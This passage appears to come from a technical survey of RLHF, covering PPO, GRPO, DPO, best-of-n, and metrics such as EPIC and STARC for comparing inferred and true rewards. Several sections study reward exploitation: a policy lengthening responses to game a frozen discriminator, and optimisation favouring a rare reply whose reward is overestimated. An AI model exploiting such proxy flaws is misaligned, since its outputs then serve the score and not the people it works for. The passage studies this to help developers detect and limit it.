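The parameter $\lambda$ controls how far the advantage relies on the value network's later predictions. With $V_t$ for the prediction before token $t$, and zero after the last token,

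$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \big(\hat r_{t+k} + V_{t+k+1} - V_{t+k}\big)$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the later predictions cancel and the advantage depends on the actual outcome, so the estimate is unbiased but noisy. At $\lambda = 0$ only the next prediction counts, and the first token's advantage would be −0.07 even though the response turned out well. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) consider such one-step estimates unsuitable for language models because the score arrives only at the end.

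### PPO's clipped objective

Generating text is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy in training is no longer the one that generated the responses, and the advantages become less reliable the further it moves. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ of each token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it, and maximises

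$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the first token's advantage of 0.72, raising the token's probability by 20% raises the objective from 0.72 to 0.86. Raising it further leaves the objective unchanged, so the gradient is zero. If updates for other tokens lower this token's probability by 30%, the minimum is the unclipped term, 0.50, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up. For a negative advantage, lowering the probability stops raising the objective once the probability has fallen by 20%.

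*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) describes clipping as keeping the policy near its previous version, and the KL penalty as keeping it near the reference policy. With clipping alone, small updates can still add up to a large change, since ten successive increases of 20% multiply a token's probability by about six.

### RLOO and GRPO

The value network is often as large as the policy and must be trained alongside it. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replace the value network by generating several responses to the same prompt and comparing their rewards.

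In RLOO, a response's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, which is the average reward of the other responses in the group. Suppose the policy generates A, A, B and C, with rewards of 0.22, 0.22, 1.00 and 1.59 after the KL penalty. The responses other than C average 0.48, so C's advantage is 1.59 − 0.48 = 1.11. B's is 0.32 and each A's is −0.72. According to the RLHF Book, leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

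GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group from each score and, in its original form, divides by the group's standard deviation. It usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, so it compares the raw scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2. Their average is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.83, which gives advantages of −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping.

Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so they cannot credit a good sentence in a bad answer. This limitation may matter little. In *Back to Basics* (2024), plain REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate on every combination of dataset and model, and RLOO also beat PPO. Brown and colleagues found signs that a value network helps their method, which generates only one response per prompt and so has no others to compare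 it with.

### The size of β

Published values of $\beta$ range from 0.1 in the toxicity experiment on the larger Pythia model to 0.0001 in some work on repeated RLHF. These values are not comparable, because every reward model has its own scale. Rather than setting $\beta$ directly, a developer can choose how far the policy should move and let the program find $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues did this by raising $\beta$ when the measured KL divergence exceeded a target and lowering it when the divergence fell short.

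Training is also noisy enough to hide the effect of $\beta$. When Brown and colleagues varied $\beta$ for a one-billion-parameter model, runs that ended with a larger KL divergence did not reliably score higher.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty is a last resort because it limits the effect of a wrong reward without correcting it. Correcting the reward is better when a developer knows what to correct. The penalty also limits the effect of errors nobody has noticed, such as the score of 8 for reply D in the earlier example.

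### Normalising and clipping scores

Subtracting a constant from every score is harmless and can spare the value network from learning it. But dividing the scores by 10 without also dividing $\beta$ by 10 makes the penalty ten times stronger relative to the scores.

GRPO rescales the scores for each prompt separately by dividing by their standard deviation. Scores of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 therefore produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 2, so a difference that may be noise in the reward model affects the policy as strongly as a real one. PPO implementations often standardise advantages too, but they do so across the batch and after including the KL penalty, which rescales the score and the penalty together and keeps the balance between them the same.

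Capping scores gives some protection against extreme errors. If the developer caps all scores at 2, the highest score among the usual replies, D's share of the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ falls from 52% to 0.3%. But a reply that really deserves a 3 then scores no higher than C.

### The starting checkpoint and repeated rounds

The optimal policy depends on the reference policy, not on where training starts. In practice, however, training stops before reaching the optimum, and it can reinforce only responses that the policy generates. Starting from a model that already writes sensible answers makes it feasible to find high-reward responses.

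Developers have to choose a checkpoint again if they refit the reward model during training. Refitting it on comparisons of the current policy's responses corrects the errors that the policy has started to exploit.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process on a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward and labelled new pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts in each round. They then trained a much smaller reward model on the labels and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps.

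True reward improved from round to round, though the gains slowed after the third. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest model alone, at least when the models were small.

Restarting the policy from the supervised checkpoint in every round was the most reliable choice, even though it discards earlier training. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the damage from that round. Their average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, because their outputs had become too uniform to include good alternatives that a better reward model could reinforce. A developer who plans to refit the reward should therefore keep the original checkpoint.

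### Best-of-n

Best-of-n uses the inferred reward without training the policy. The reference policy generates $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

The selected responses still follow a new distribution, and its KL divergence from the reference policy has a simple bound. Rank a response by the fraction $u$ of the reference policy's responses that score below it. If no two responses tie, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 before selection. The best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ could be the winner and the other $n-1$ must all rank below it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density under the new distribution:

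$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Ties can only reduce it. The bound is 0.64 nats at $n = 4$, 1.8 at $n = 16$ and about 4.5 at $n = 256$.

In the three-reply example, best-of-4 gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59. Its expected reward is 1.53 at a divergence of 0.56 nats, and the highest expected reward any policy can reach at that divergence is 1.55.

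Best-of-n also limits how much more common a rare mistake can become, because selection, unlike training, cannot multiply any response's probability by more than $n$. Reply D, with a reference probability of 0.001, would come up 1.6% of the time with best-of-16 and 23% with best-of-256.

Best-of-$n$ sampling requires $n$ generations for every answer for as long as the model is in use, and each further nat of KL divergence from the original policy takes nearly three times as many. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, PPO moved policies more than 200 nats, which no feasible number of samples could match.

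### DPO and the limits of its equivalence

Because DPO uses $\beta$ times the policy's own log-ratio as the reward, it can train on recorded comparisons with no sampling and no value network. Its loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

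At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, so the predicted preference is 50%. With unlimited comparisons of A, B and C at $\beta = 1$, training converges when the differences between the log-ratios equal the true reward differences. The resulting policy is also the optimal policy for RLHF, and it gives C a probability of 0.53.

The argument assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which real networks cannot do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds only the closest reward that the policy can express, and which reward is closest depends on which pairs people compared most often.

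Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, all equally likely at first. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the probability of the first response lowers that of the second, which is the best. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third. At $\beta = 1$, DPO fits those comparisons by setting $\theta$ close to 1. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.85. With enough labels overall, a separate reward model can learn the second response's reward from the few remaining comparisons. RLHF with the same one-parameter policy would then set $\theta$ close to −1, giving an average reward of about 2.42.

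Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method wins with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

In a test with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 policy and a known true reward, RLHF did better than DPO when the first half of the policy's layers was frozen, but worse when the reward model was restricted instead.

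RLHF also has an advantage when data is limited, because a reward model only has to score finished responses, while a DPO policy has to learn, for each token, how good the continuations are likely to be, which depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. Shi and colleagues construct a task where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink roughly as $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model was more accurate than DPO as data became scarce.

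Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different limit. They argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, which requires

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)}{\beta}$$

The condition fails for A and B at $\beta = 2$, where the left side is −0.51 and the right side is −0.50. The optimal policy gives A 32.5% of the time and B 32.2%, although B has the higher reward. DPO with unlimited comparisons reaches exactly the same percentages, because the algebra behind it holds whichever reply is more likely. The condition therefore identifies cases where the optimum that RLHF and DPO share is undesirable. Yang and colleagues partly concede this when they note that RLHF also favours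 the worse reply in these cases.

Their practical concern is stronger. DPO's loss can fall while the policy still prefers the rejected response, and the gradient weakens as the loss falls. To counter this, they added a margin to the loss, which raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 28.9% with ordinary DPO to 32.6%.

### PARED, a reward over eight features

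*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) combines many of these choices in a method called PARED. It infers a reward from demonstrations, much as GAIL does, but its discriminator takes only eight numbers per response as input. Two are a language model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, five measure how much of the text belongs to each of five automatically extracted topics, and the last is length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their products, so anyone can read its coefficients. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the discriminator gives to a response being a demonstration.

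GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues used GRPO with $\beta = 0.01$ to train the policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. They started either from the original model or from a checkpoint they had fine-tuned on the demonstrations. In the main version, they refitted the discriminator throughout training on the policy's recent responses. Another language model compared each policy's answers with the original model's in both orders, and a comparison counted as a tie if the two results disagreed.

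| Training on the reward | Win rate, starting from the base model | Win rate, starting from the fine-tuned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Maximising helpfulness and harmlessness ratings | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED, refitted | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| PARED, frozen | 67.0% | 58.1% |

The win rates exclude ties, so the 85.8% comes from 599 wins and 99 losses in 800 comparisons. Starting from the fine-tuned checkpoint, maximising the two ratings directly made the policy worse than fine-tuning alone, while learning the feature weights from the demonstrations made it better. This ranking did not hold on Gemma 3 4B, where maximising the ratings from the fine-tuned checkpoint won 75.9% of decided comparisons and PARED won 61.8%.

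The researchers also used the reward for best-of-16 selection among responses from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The selected response beat a random alternative in 58.2% of decided comparisons overall, and the 54.1% rate for adults was within the range of chance. This is a weak result for a discriminator that ranked a demonstration above a model response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. The researchers suggest that the 16 candidates were too alike. Telling GPT-5.1's writing from another model's is also easier than finding the best of several answers by one model. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of text, with and without the instructions used for the demonstrations, the share of demonstrations ranked higher fell from 87.5% to 67.6% across both audiences.

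#### Length exploitation

The frozen reward failed, and its coefficients help explain why: they gave longer responses higher scores for both audiences. During training, the policy's average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. For adults, the length terms alone multiply the odds that a response is a demonstration by about ten over that increase, before interactions with other features. By the end, the discriminator ranked the policy's responses above real demonstrations more than 90% of the time, but the policy was much worse than the fine-tuned checkpoint it started from.

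With refitting, response length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens. Once the policy's responses grew longer than the demonstrations, greater length no longer indicated that a response was a demonstration, so the refitted coefficients stopped rewarding it. The policy trained with refitted coefficients won 84.2% of decided comparisons against the policy trained with frozen ones.

Removing length from the features worked about as well as refitting the reward. Without length, training from the fine-tuned checkpoint gave a win rate of 83.7% with a frozen reward and 84.6% with a refitted one. Training from the base model gave 83.2% and 84.6%. Refitting therefore mattered most when the reward contained a feature the policy could exploit. It doesn't require anyone to identify that feature in advance, but it can only correct differences that show up in the chosen features.

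It is less clear why PARED improved the fine-tuned policy. Refitting should move the policy closer to the demonstrations, but a measure of the distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during training. The discriminator could barely distinguish the policy from the demonstrations at the start or end of training. The judge may have preferred some aspect of style that the reward encouraged by accident. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because each condition had only one training run.

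## Comparing the inferred reward with the true one directly

Wiliński and colleagues could not fully explain why PARED improved their fine-tuned policy, and they had no true reward for chat replies to check it against. A researcher who knows the true reward can compare the inferred reward with it directly, without training a policy on either.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) recommends comparing the inferred reward with the true one directly, because testing a trained policy can make a correct reward look bad if the training run fails, or a wrong reward look good if its errors happen not to affect the test. Suppose the true reward ranks reply C first, B second and A last, while the inferred reward also ranks C first but puts A above B. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained on the inferred reward always gives C, the correct reply. If C later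 becomes unavailable, the policy gives A, even though B is better.

### Where the true reward comes from

In a simulated task, the simulator supplies the true reward, such as success in a maze. For text, some researchers use a classifier, as Ziegler and colleagues did for positive sentiment and Joselowitz and colleagues for toxicity. For broad qualities such as helpfulness, researchers usually use a large reward model in place of human judges. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, to label the comparisons for their own reward models and then to score the trained policies.

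Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) extended the same idea in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served once as the true reward, with the other nine as inferred rewards, which gave 90 pairs.

A stand-in gives consistent scores for any text, even text no labeller has seen, and a researcher can train a policy on it for comparison. Using one requires assuming that an inferred reward differs from the stand-in in much the same way as it would from people's judgements. Wen and colleagues' ten models share an architecture and most of their data, so they may all overrate the same strange outputs, which would then be counted as good in the experiment.

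Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with another stand-in, which is a partial check, and got similar results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, went further and had people on a crowdsourcing platform judge the trained models. Using human judges only partly solves the problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so a reply that misleads labellers in training is likely to mislead them again.

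### Accuracy, rank correlation and calibration

The most common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the inferred and true rewards rank in the same order. With more than two responses per prompt, a researcher can calculate a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. Some measures borrowed from search engines, such as normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), give extra weight to the top of the ranking.

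A reward model is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one option a 73% chance of being preferred, labellers prefer that option 73% of the time.

Wen and colleagues tested how well each measure predicts the result of optimisation. For every pair of rewards, they calculated how much optimising the inferred reward improved the true reward, as a share of the improvement from optimising the true reward itself. They then correlated this share with each measure.

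| Measure | Correlation with best-of-n results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

The ranking measures are too close to tell apart, given their margins of error. Calibration error predicts almost nothing, which makes sense because a reward model can be calibrated but useless. For example, a model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair and is right half the time. Calibration probably matters more in ordinary RLHF than in this test, because it reflects the scale of the reward, which affects how the reward weighs against a KL penalty, and Wen and colleagues ran PPO without one.

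They also varied which responses the test included. The most informative pairs for best-of-n contained a middling response and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a top response and a middling one. PPO moves the policy further, so by the end of training it is mostly choosing among responses that are already good.

### EPIC

In a task with several steps, two rewards can differ at almost every step and still lead to the same behaviour, like the original and shaped rewards for the robot in the hall and kitchen. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such differences. It starts by putting each reward into a standard form:

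$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action. Any shaping potential in $R$ also appears in the averages with the opposite sign, so it cancels. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps, the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling, and 1 for opposite rewards.

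For single replies to one prompt, the standard form is the reward minus its average. In one example, the true rewards of replies A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and the inferred rewards are 0, 1.9 and 2. Pairwise accuracy is 100%, but with the replies weighted equally, the correlation is 0.89 and the distance is 0.24.

EPIC distances also obey the triangle inequality, which bounds the error from using a stand-in for the true reward. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and an inferred reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the inferred reward is within 0.15 of the true one. For human preferences, though, nobody can measure the distance between the stand-in and the true reward.

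Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, provided the coverage distribution includes the steps the optimal policies take. They tested this condition in a simulated maze with a reward they called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the real goal.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random behaviour | EPIC distance, expert behaviour | EPIC distance, mixture | True reward after training on it |
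|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

When measured on random or expert behaviour, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than either of the rewards that trained good policies. Its flaw shows up only on the mixture of the two, because the agent then gets past the wall often enough, and wanders enough, to reach the spot. For the other rewards, EPIC predicted training results well, even in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

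A drawback of broad coverage is that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022).

### STARC, with a calculation by hand

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignores the other undetectable change in behaviour data, moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action. STARC stands for standardised reward comparison. The first step is a standard form that removes both kinds of difference. One choice uses the value $V^\pi$ of any fixed policy:

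$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

In the robot example, suppose the fixed policy chooses a room at random. The original reward then gives both rooms a value of 5, while the shaped reward gives the hall a value of 5 and the kitchen −5. For entering the kitchen from the hall, the formula gives 1 − 5 + 4.5 = 0.5 with the original reward and 10 − 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 with the shaped one. The results also match for the other three steps, so the distance between the two rewards is zero.

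The next step divides each standardised reward by its size to remove the scale, and the last step measures how far apart the results are. For the three replies, we can subtract each reward's average, divide by the sum of the absolute values, and add up the absolute differences between the two results.

| Rewards for A, B, C | Minus the average | Divided by size | Distance from true reward | Largest possible loss |
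|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (true) | −1, 0, 1 | −0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 5, 15, 25 | −10, 0, 10 | −0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | −1.3, 0.6, 0.7 | −0.50, 0.23, 0.27 | 0.46 | 45% |
| 0, 2, 1 | −1, 1, 0 | −0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.50, 0, −0.50 | 2.00 | 100% |

The last column gives the largest possible loss of true reward from switching to a policy with at least as high an inferred reward, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. If the inferred rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1.9 and 2, always giving B has an inferred reward of 1.9, and so does giving C 95% of the time and A 5%. The true rewards of these policies are 1 and 1.9, so switching from the mix of C and A to always giving B loses 0.9 out of a range of 2.

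The distance and the loss rise together, and Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds for every STARC distance $d$ in any finite environment. There is a constant $U$ such that whenever the inferred reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$,

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big) \cdot d$$

where $J$ is expected true reward. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance always makes a large loss possible. EPIC has neither property under this definition of regret. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

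These guarantees have limits in RLHF. STARC counts 5, 15 and 25 as perfect, but without a change in $\beta$ those rewards would make the policy give C almost every time. Estimates from samples are also noisy, and the noise only increases the estimated distance. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0. They estimated 1.71 for opposite rewards, so the estimates still put the two pairs in the right order.

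### Failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning

*Learning from Failures* uses a STARC distance to evaluate rewards inferred from language models. The researchers used PPO to make several small models less toxic, with a public toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each model family, they then collected 20,000 pairs of outputs, each with one output from before RLHF and one from after. Because the pairs come from actual models, they provide a test that the final version of Joselowitz and colleagues' paper lacks.

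Their method, failure-aware IRL, assumes that the most informative pairs are the ones the reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. The reward is a sum of two parts, $R = R_D + R_F$. All the pairs train the first part, and the failures train the second, under a stricter loss that demands a wider gap or a more decisive preference. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{fail}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w_F\|^2$$

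where $w_F$ holds the weights of the second part and $\lambda$ starts at 10 and decays. In one version, a pair is a failure if the gap between its scores is below a threshold, and the share of pairs that count as failures falls from 20% to zero during training. In the other, ground-truth toxicity labels identify the failures. An outsider auditing an unknown reward could use only the version with the threshold.

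The researchers compared both versions with standard methods on Pythia-410M. F1 and AUC measure how well the reward works as a classifier. Higher is better for both, while lower is better for the STARC distance.

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware maximum margin, labelled failures | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
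| Failure-aware maximum entropy, labelled failures | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware maximum margin, threshold | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, threshold | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best classifier, in the bottom row, is further from the true reward (0.822) than plain maximum entropy is (0.709). The paper's text contradicts the table, stating that the threshold version has the lowest distance and cuts the error by up to 24%. In the table, the threshold raises the distance by 16% for maximum entropy and by 24% for maximum margin, and only the versions with labels reduce it.

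An inferred reward can classify texts better and yet be further from the true reward. F1 depends on whether texts fall on the right side of a threshold and AUC on whether they are in the right order, while STARC depends on the size of every difference in reward. Forcing wide gaps between texts with nearly equal rewards can make the classes easier to separate but distort those differences. Similarly, rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2 rank the replies perfectly but are at a distance of 0.46 from the true reward.

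The size of the distances is harder to interpret, because the paper gives two formulas for STARC. The main text uses the calculation applied above to the three replies, while the appendix uses the average squared error after rescaling the true reward to fit the inferred one. Multiplying the inferred reward by 10 multiplies that error by 100, so a method that widens gaps would score worse even if its reward were otherwise correct. With either formula, the guarantee about regret does not hold when the distance is computed on a sample of texts, because it requires every possible response.

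The results depended heavily on which pairs were used. The distance between the inferred and true rewards fell for all methods as more pairs contained a toxic output from before RLHF and a non-toxic one from after. When such pairs were scarce, failure-aware IRL did no better than the standard methods and sometimes did slightly worse.

The researchers also repeated RLHF with the inferred rewards. Toxicity rates were about 6% with the failure-aware reward, 9% with a standard IRL reward and 4% with the true reward. These results are encouraging, but the retrained model was SmolLM2-360M, not a Pythia model, so they don't show which column of the Pythia table matters more.

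#### What the shrinking set proves

The theorem shows that stricter requirements shrink the set of possible rewards, but the distance to the true reward can still increase because the smaller set may exclude it. The researchers are therefore wrong to conclude from the theorem that the distance cannot increase. Suppose we know that A's reward is 0 and B's is 1, and the data allow C's to be anything from 1 to 5. C's true reward is 2. Requiring C's reward to exceed B's by at least 1.5 narrows the range to 2.5 to 5, which excludes the true value. Shrinking a set can remove the rewards furthest from the true one, but it can never bring the closest one nearer. The table is a counterexample to the researchers' conclusion, since the distance rose.

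The proof is also incomplete for the version that lowers a temperature to make preferences more decisive. It assumes that a lower temperature always raises the loss, but this is true only for pairs in the wrong order. For a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 0.2, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 0.60 to 0.51.

### Why a small average error is not enough

All these measures average over some set of responses, and optimisation can move the policy towards responses outside that set. In a milder version of the example with the rare reply D, the reference policy gives D with probability 0.001, and D's true reward is now 0, the same as A's. The reward model scores D at 10 but scores A, B and C exactly right.

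The mean error over the reference policy's replies is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. When two of those replies have different true rewards, the reward model orders them correctly 99.8% of the time. Yet at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives D 89% of the time. The expected inferred reward rises from 0.71 to 9.03, while the expected true reward falls from 0.70 to 0.15. With a correct reward, the expected true reward would have risen to 1.35.

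EPIC has the same weakness here as it had with Mirage. The distance between the two rewards is 0.19 over the reference policy's replies, but 0.83 when the four replies are weighted equally.

The mean error cannot reveal the danger, because the same mean can come from a small error on a common reply or a huge error on a rare one. If D has reference probability $p$ and the mean error is $\epsilon$, the error on D is $\epsilon/p$, and D's weight in the optimal policy, before normalising, is

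$$p \, \exp\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{p\,\beta}\right)$$

As $p$ falls, the exponential grows much faster than $p$ shrinks. Every row below has a mean error of 0.01.

| Reference probability of D | Inferred reward of D | Optimal probability of D | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 1.34 |
| 0.002 | 5 | 10% | 1.22 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 89% | 0.15 |
| 0.0005 | 20 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

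Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this problem, which they call error–regret mismatch, in general in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that for a given data distribution, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic distributions under which a reward with that error leads to high regret. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty such as the KL term.

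The example shows why both results hold. If the mean error is $\epsilon$ and every reply has a reference probability of at least $p_{\min}$, the error on any single reply is at most $\epsilon/p_{\min}$, and the policy that maximises the inferred reward loses at most $2\epsilon/p_{\min}$. With four replies, $p_{\min} = 0.001$ and a mean error of 0.01, the limit on the loss is 20, which is useless because true rewards run from 0 to 2 and the loss can never exceed 2. Lowering the limit to 0.2 would require a mean error of 0.0001. A language model with $10^{113}$ possible continuations gives some of them probabilities so small that no achievable mean error would provide a useful guarantee.

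A real training run may still avoid D. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that, over a fixed training time, wrong rewards for sufficiently improbable outputs hardly affect the policy. In their simplest case, which has no KL penalty, each reply has its own logit, which rises at a rate equal to the reply's probability times its advantage. That rate starts at 0.001 × 9.29, or about 0.009, for D and 0.2 × 1.29, or about 0.26, for C, so C's logit initially rises 28 times as fast. But the probability that counts as sufficiently small shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee is much weaker for long runs than for short ones.

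### Reward-model accuracy as a predictor

Developers mostly choose reward models by their accuracy on public comparisons, so it matters whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. Wen and colleagues describe a simple case in which it should. The inferred reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are normally distributed with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$. They solved for the accuracy numerically, but it is exactly $1 - \arctan(\sigma/\sigma_r)/\pi$. Each extra unit of inferred reward brings $\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2)$ units of true reward on average, which is 0.5 units at 75% accuracy and 0.9 at 90%.

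In their experiments, accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results. Rewards with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The noise in a real reward model depends on the response, and the error on D is an extreme example of this.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a wider gap between the two uses. Each test item has one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven benchmarks. When the researchers used PPO to train policies on 17 reward models, the score could be used to identify poor reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all because they had started from a different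 model than the policy. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

Best-of-n is easier to predict than PPO because it uses only the order of the scores, and the policy that generates the responses does not change. PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce, no matter how accurately it ranks them. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer.

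They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on several reward models, including one made by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. This perfectly accurate reward improved the policy more slowly than rewards that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's own outputs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, some inferred rewards worked better than the true one. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation means little because it comes from a handful of rewards, one of which was designed to be accurate but slow. With longer training, policies trained on inferred rewards levelled off sooner, and true reward could fall, so accuracy matters more the longer training continues. Slow training may also help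 explain why *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models.

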